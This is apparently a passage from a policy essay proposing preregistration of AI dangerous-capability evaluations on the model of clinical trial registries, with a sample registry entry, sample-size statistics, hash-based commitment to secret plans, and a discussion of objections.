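Some proposals for AI evaluations already include parts of trial registration. Kaur proposes that developers register the categories of harm, the failure rates a test should detect, the sampling method and the decision rule. The framework from Ghosh and colleagues includes preregistration of a test's design, though commitments made before a run are recorded in separate registries, not in their database. STREAM already rewards developers for registering which results would change their conclusions.

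A registry could require entries only for tests that a developer wants to use to rule out a capability. *Exploratory* testing looks for problems nobody has thought of, and staff should be free to change direction whenever they find something interesting. *Confirmatory* testing checks a specific claim under rules fixed in advance. If exploration produces a working attack on a browser, the attack is evidence of the capability whether or not anyone planned the test. But if exploration finds nothing, readers don't know how many approaches the staff tried or when they would have stopped. When exploratory work turns up a worrying lead, the developer could register a confirmatory test of it with new tasks.

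### A sample entry

Developer A, the careful one of the two hypothetical developers, reported "12% on a 50-task suite, below our threshold". A could have registered the test like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | Given ten attempts at each task, the model can solve fewer than 20% of hacking tasks of this kind |
| Model | The release candidate, with safeguards off; repeat the test if its weights change |
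| Tasks | 50, which an outside institute will draw at random from its private collection after registration |
| Elicitation | Try several tool set-ups on 20 practice tasks, then use the best one for the test |
| Budget | Three weeks of testing; ten attempts per task, with up to 10 million tokens each |
| Primary outcome | Number of tasks solved at least once |
| Ruling-out score | Four or fewer |
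| If the model solves five or more | Treat it as having the capability |
| Crashes and refusals | Repeat a crashed run; count a task as solved if the model refused it every time |
| Work already done | 15 versions of the prompt, tried on practice tasks only |

The claim sets the highest score that rules out the capability at four of the 50 tasks. With four solved, the 95% Wilson interval extends up to 18.8%, which is below 20%, but with five it extends to 21.4%. Developer A's model solved six, so under this entry A would have had to treat the model as having the capability. Without an entry, A could choose the threshold after seeing the score.

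A could also check before running the test whether it had enough tasks. Assuming the tasks are independent, a model that can solve 20% of them would wrongly pass about 2% of the time, but a model that can solve only 10% would pass 43% of the time. If A expected a result near 10%, it would do better to use 120 tasks and set the limit at 15 solved tasks. A model that can solve 10% would stay within that limit more than 80% of the time.

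The row on work already done comes from *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a template for researchers. Readers need to know if researchers tried 15 prompts, even though this is often a normal part of designing an experiment, because the researchers may have picked the prompt that gave the result they hoped for. In a rule-out test, staff could settle on a prompt that makes the model look weak.

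If something goes wrong during a test, evaluators can depart from their plan and report the result with and without the change. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models leave out important medical information, does this in a table of deviations. The researchers had planned to exclude empty answers but counted GPT-5.2's as serious omissions. The table shows that under the original plan, five of the six models would have met the study's criterion and GPT-5.2 would have missed it, so readers can see which conclusion depends on the change.

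### Fixing a secret plan in time

A developer may have good reason to keep a weapons test secret, but readers still need proof that the plan came before the results. A *cryptographic hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a file, can provide that proof. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the code can be written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. No one knows a practical way to reconstruct an unknown file from its code or to make a second file with the same code.

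The developer would:

1. write the full plan and add a long random string to the file
2. calculate the hash and post it on a registry that records the date
3. run the test
4. give the file to the public, or to a government tester if it is hazardous
5. let the recipient recalculate the hash and confirm that it matches

The random string stops outsiders from guessing what the plan says. Without it, someone who knew everything in A's plan except the ruling-out score could calculate the hash for each score from 0 to 50 and see which one matched. The developer can also hash each part of the plan separately, with its own random string. It could then reveal the ruling-out score to everyone and the prompts only to the government tester.

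A hash proves only that the file existed by a certain date. A developer could post 51 hashes for plans with different ruling-out scores and later reveal only the convenient plan. The registry therefore has to link each hash to a named test and require the developer to account for all the hashes.

Some AI researchers already work this way. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) fixed its plan with a SHA-256 hash, logged every later change, and disclosed that three of its training runs predated the plan. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) stated in advance what it would claim after each possible result, including failure, and reported that all three of its first-stage tests failed. It used MD5, an older hash that is a poor choice when readers may distrust the author, because people can create two different files with the same MD5 hash.

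These were research experiments, not safety tests for a product launch. The closest known precedent among frontier developers is from OpenAI, which registered thresholds for GPT-4o's persuasion tests before running them. No developer or government institute appears to have published full plans for its dangerous-capability evaluations in advance, although some may have such plans internally.

### Where the analogy breaks down

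A drug normally stays the same compound throughout a trial, but developers often keep training a model while they test it. A plan therefore has to specify which version counts and what happens if that version changes. *Located but Not Releasable* sensibly lets researchers amend a plan only before they collect the data it governs.

AI developers also work much faster. Anthropic published cards for both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September 2026, so a one-year deadline for results would be too long to be useful. Writing a new plan for every release would be a burden, but one standing plan could cover many models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to do this that guards against p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting the one that gives the desired result. The researchers tested 14 existing models, fixed their data, settings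 and thresholds on 25 March 2026, and waited for new models. The first eligible release, Grok 4.20, provided the confirmatory result, and they used five later models to explore whether it persisted. They could not have tried the analysis on Grok 4.20 beforehand because, by their account, it did not exist when they registered.

A government institute could use a standing plan in the same way. The most serious weakness of registration for AI, though, is that a developer can test its own model privately before it registers anything. A drug trial is hard to hide because it involves patients and clinics and often takes months, whereas a developer can run many benchmarks overnight and tell nobody. In the sample entry, an outside institute therefore chooses the tasks after registration. This also reduces the risk of questions leaking into training data, a risk with no real equivalent in medicine.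 The arrangement works only if the institute has enough private tasks and the developer doesn't keep the ones it has seen for later training.

The incentives also differ. A drug company usually wants its trial to find an effect, and a sloppy trial makes a real effect harder to detect. A developer trying to rule out a dangerous capability benefits from a sloppy test for the same reason. Kaplan and Irvin could treat the rise in null results as a possible sign of more honest reporting, but a rise in null results from AI developers would not be one. Developer B could register its plan to give the model one attempt at each task with default prompts, follow it exactly, and report a worthless result. If B made the plan public, registration would at least let critics object to it before B had a reassuring number to publish.

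The largest difference from clinical trials is that no regulator holds a complete file on AI evaluations. Turner and colleagues list five negative trials of the antidepressant vilazodone that no journal published. None had a registry number, so outsiders could confirm the trials took place only because the company had to submit them to the FDA. AI developers don't have to submit every test they ran to an agency to get a model approved. The European Commission can demand documents from a developer, but it may not know about a test the developer left out.

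### Objections to an AI registry

The online post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* raises several problems with a registry for researchers. Many entries might describe poor work, and the people qualified to review them may have better uses for their time. Some work will stay private. The registry could also draw attention to hazardous research, but leaving that research out might let a novice identify dangerous topics from the gaps.

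The last objection is weaker for developers' tests than for open research, because the broad subjects of those tests are already public. An entry could name the subject and give a hash of the rest. Reviewers' time is a more serious problem. If each test took as long to check as a trial in COMPare, a system card with 40 registered tests would take 40 to 280 hours. Tools such as *RegCheck* (2026), which helps people compare registrations with published papers, might reduce that time.

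The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a different objection to COMPare, arguing that planned outcomes can turn out to be "suboptimal or wrong" and that researchers should be able to improve them. This applies to AI tests too, since staff may discover a faulty grader halfway through. But CONSORT allows changes as long as researchers disclose them, and COMPare counted disclosed changes as correct reporting. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after planning it, and said so in the paper.

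Developers might also ignore a registry, as many trial sponsors did, but there is some reason to expect better from them. DeVito and colleagues found that companies and experienced sponsors were much more likely than others to report on time, and frontier developers are few, large and closely watched. Under the US law, sponsors are responsible for the accuracy of their own entries, so anyone can use the register to identify trials that appear overdue. DeVito and colleagues set up a public website that identifies these trials daily and names their sponsors. A similar website for AI could list every registered test whose result is missing although the model is on the market.
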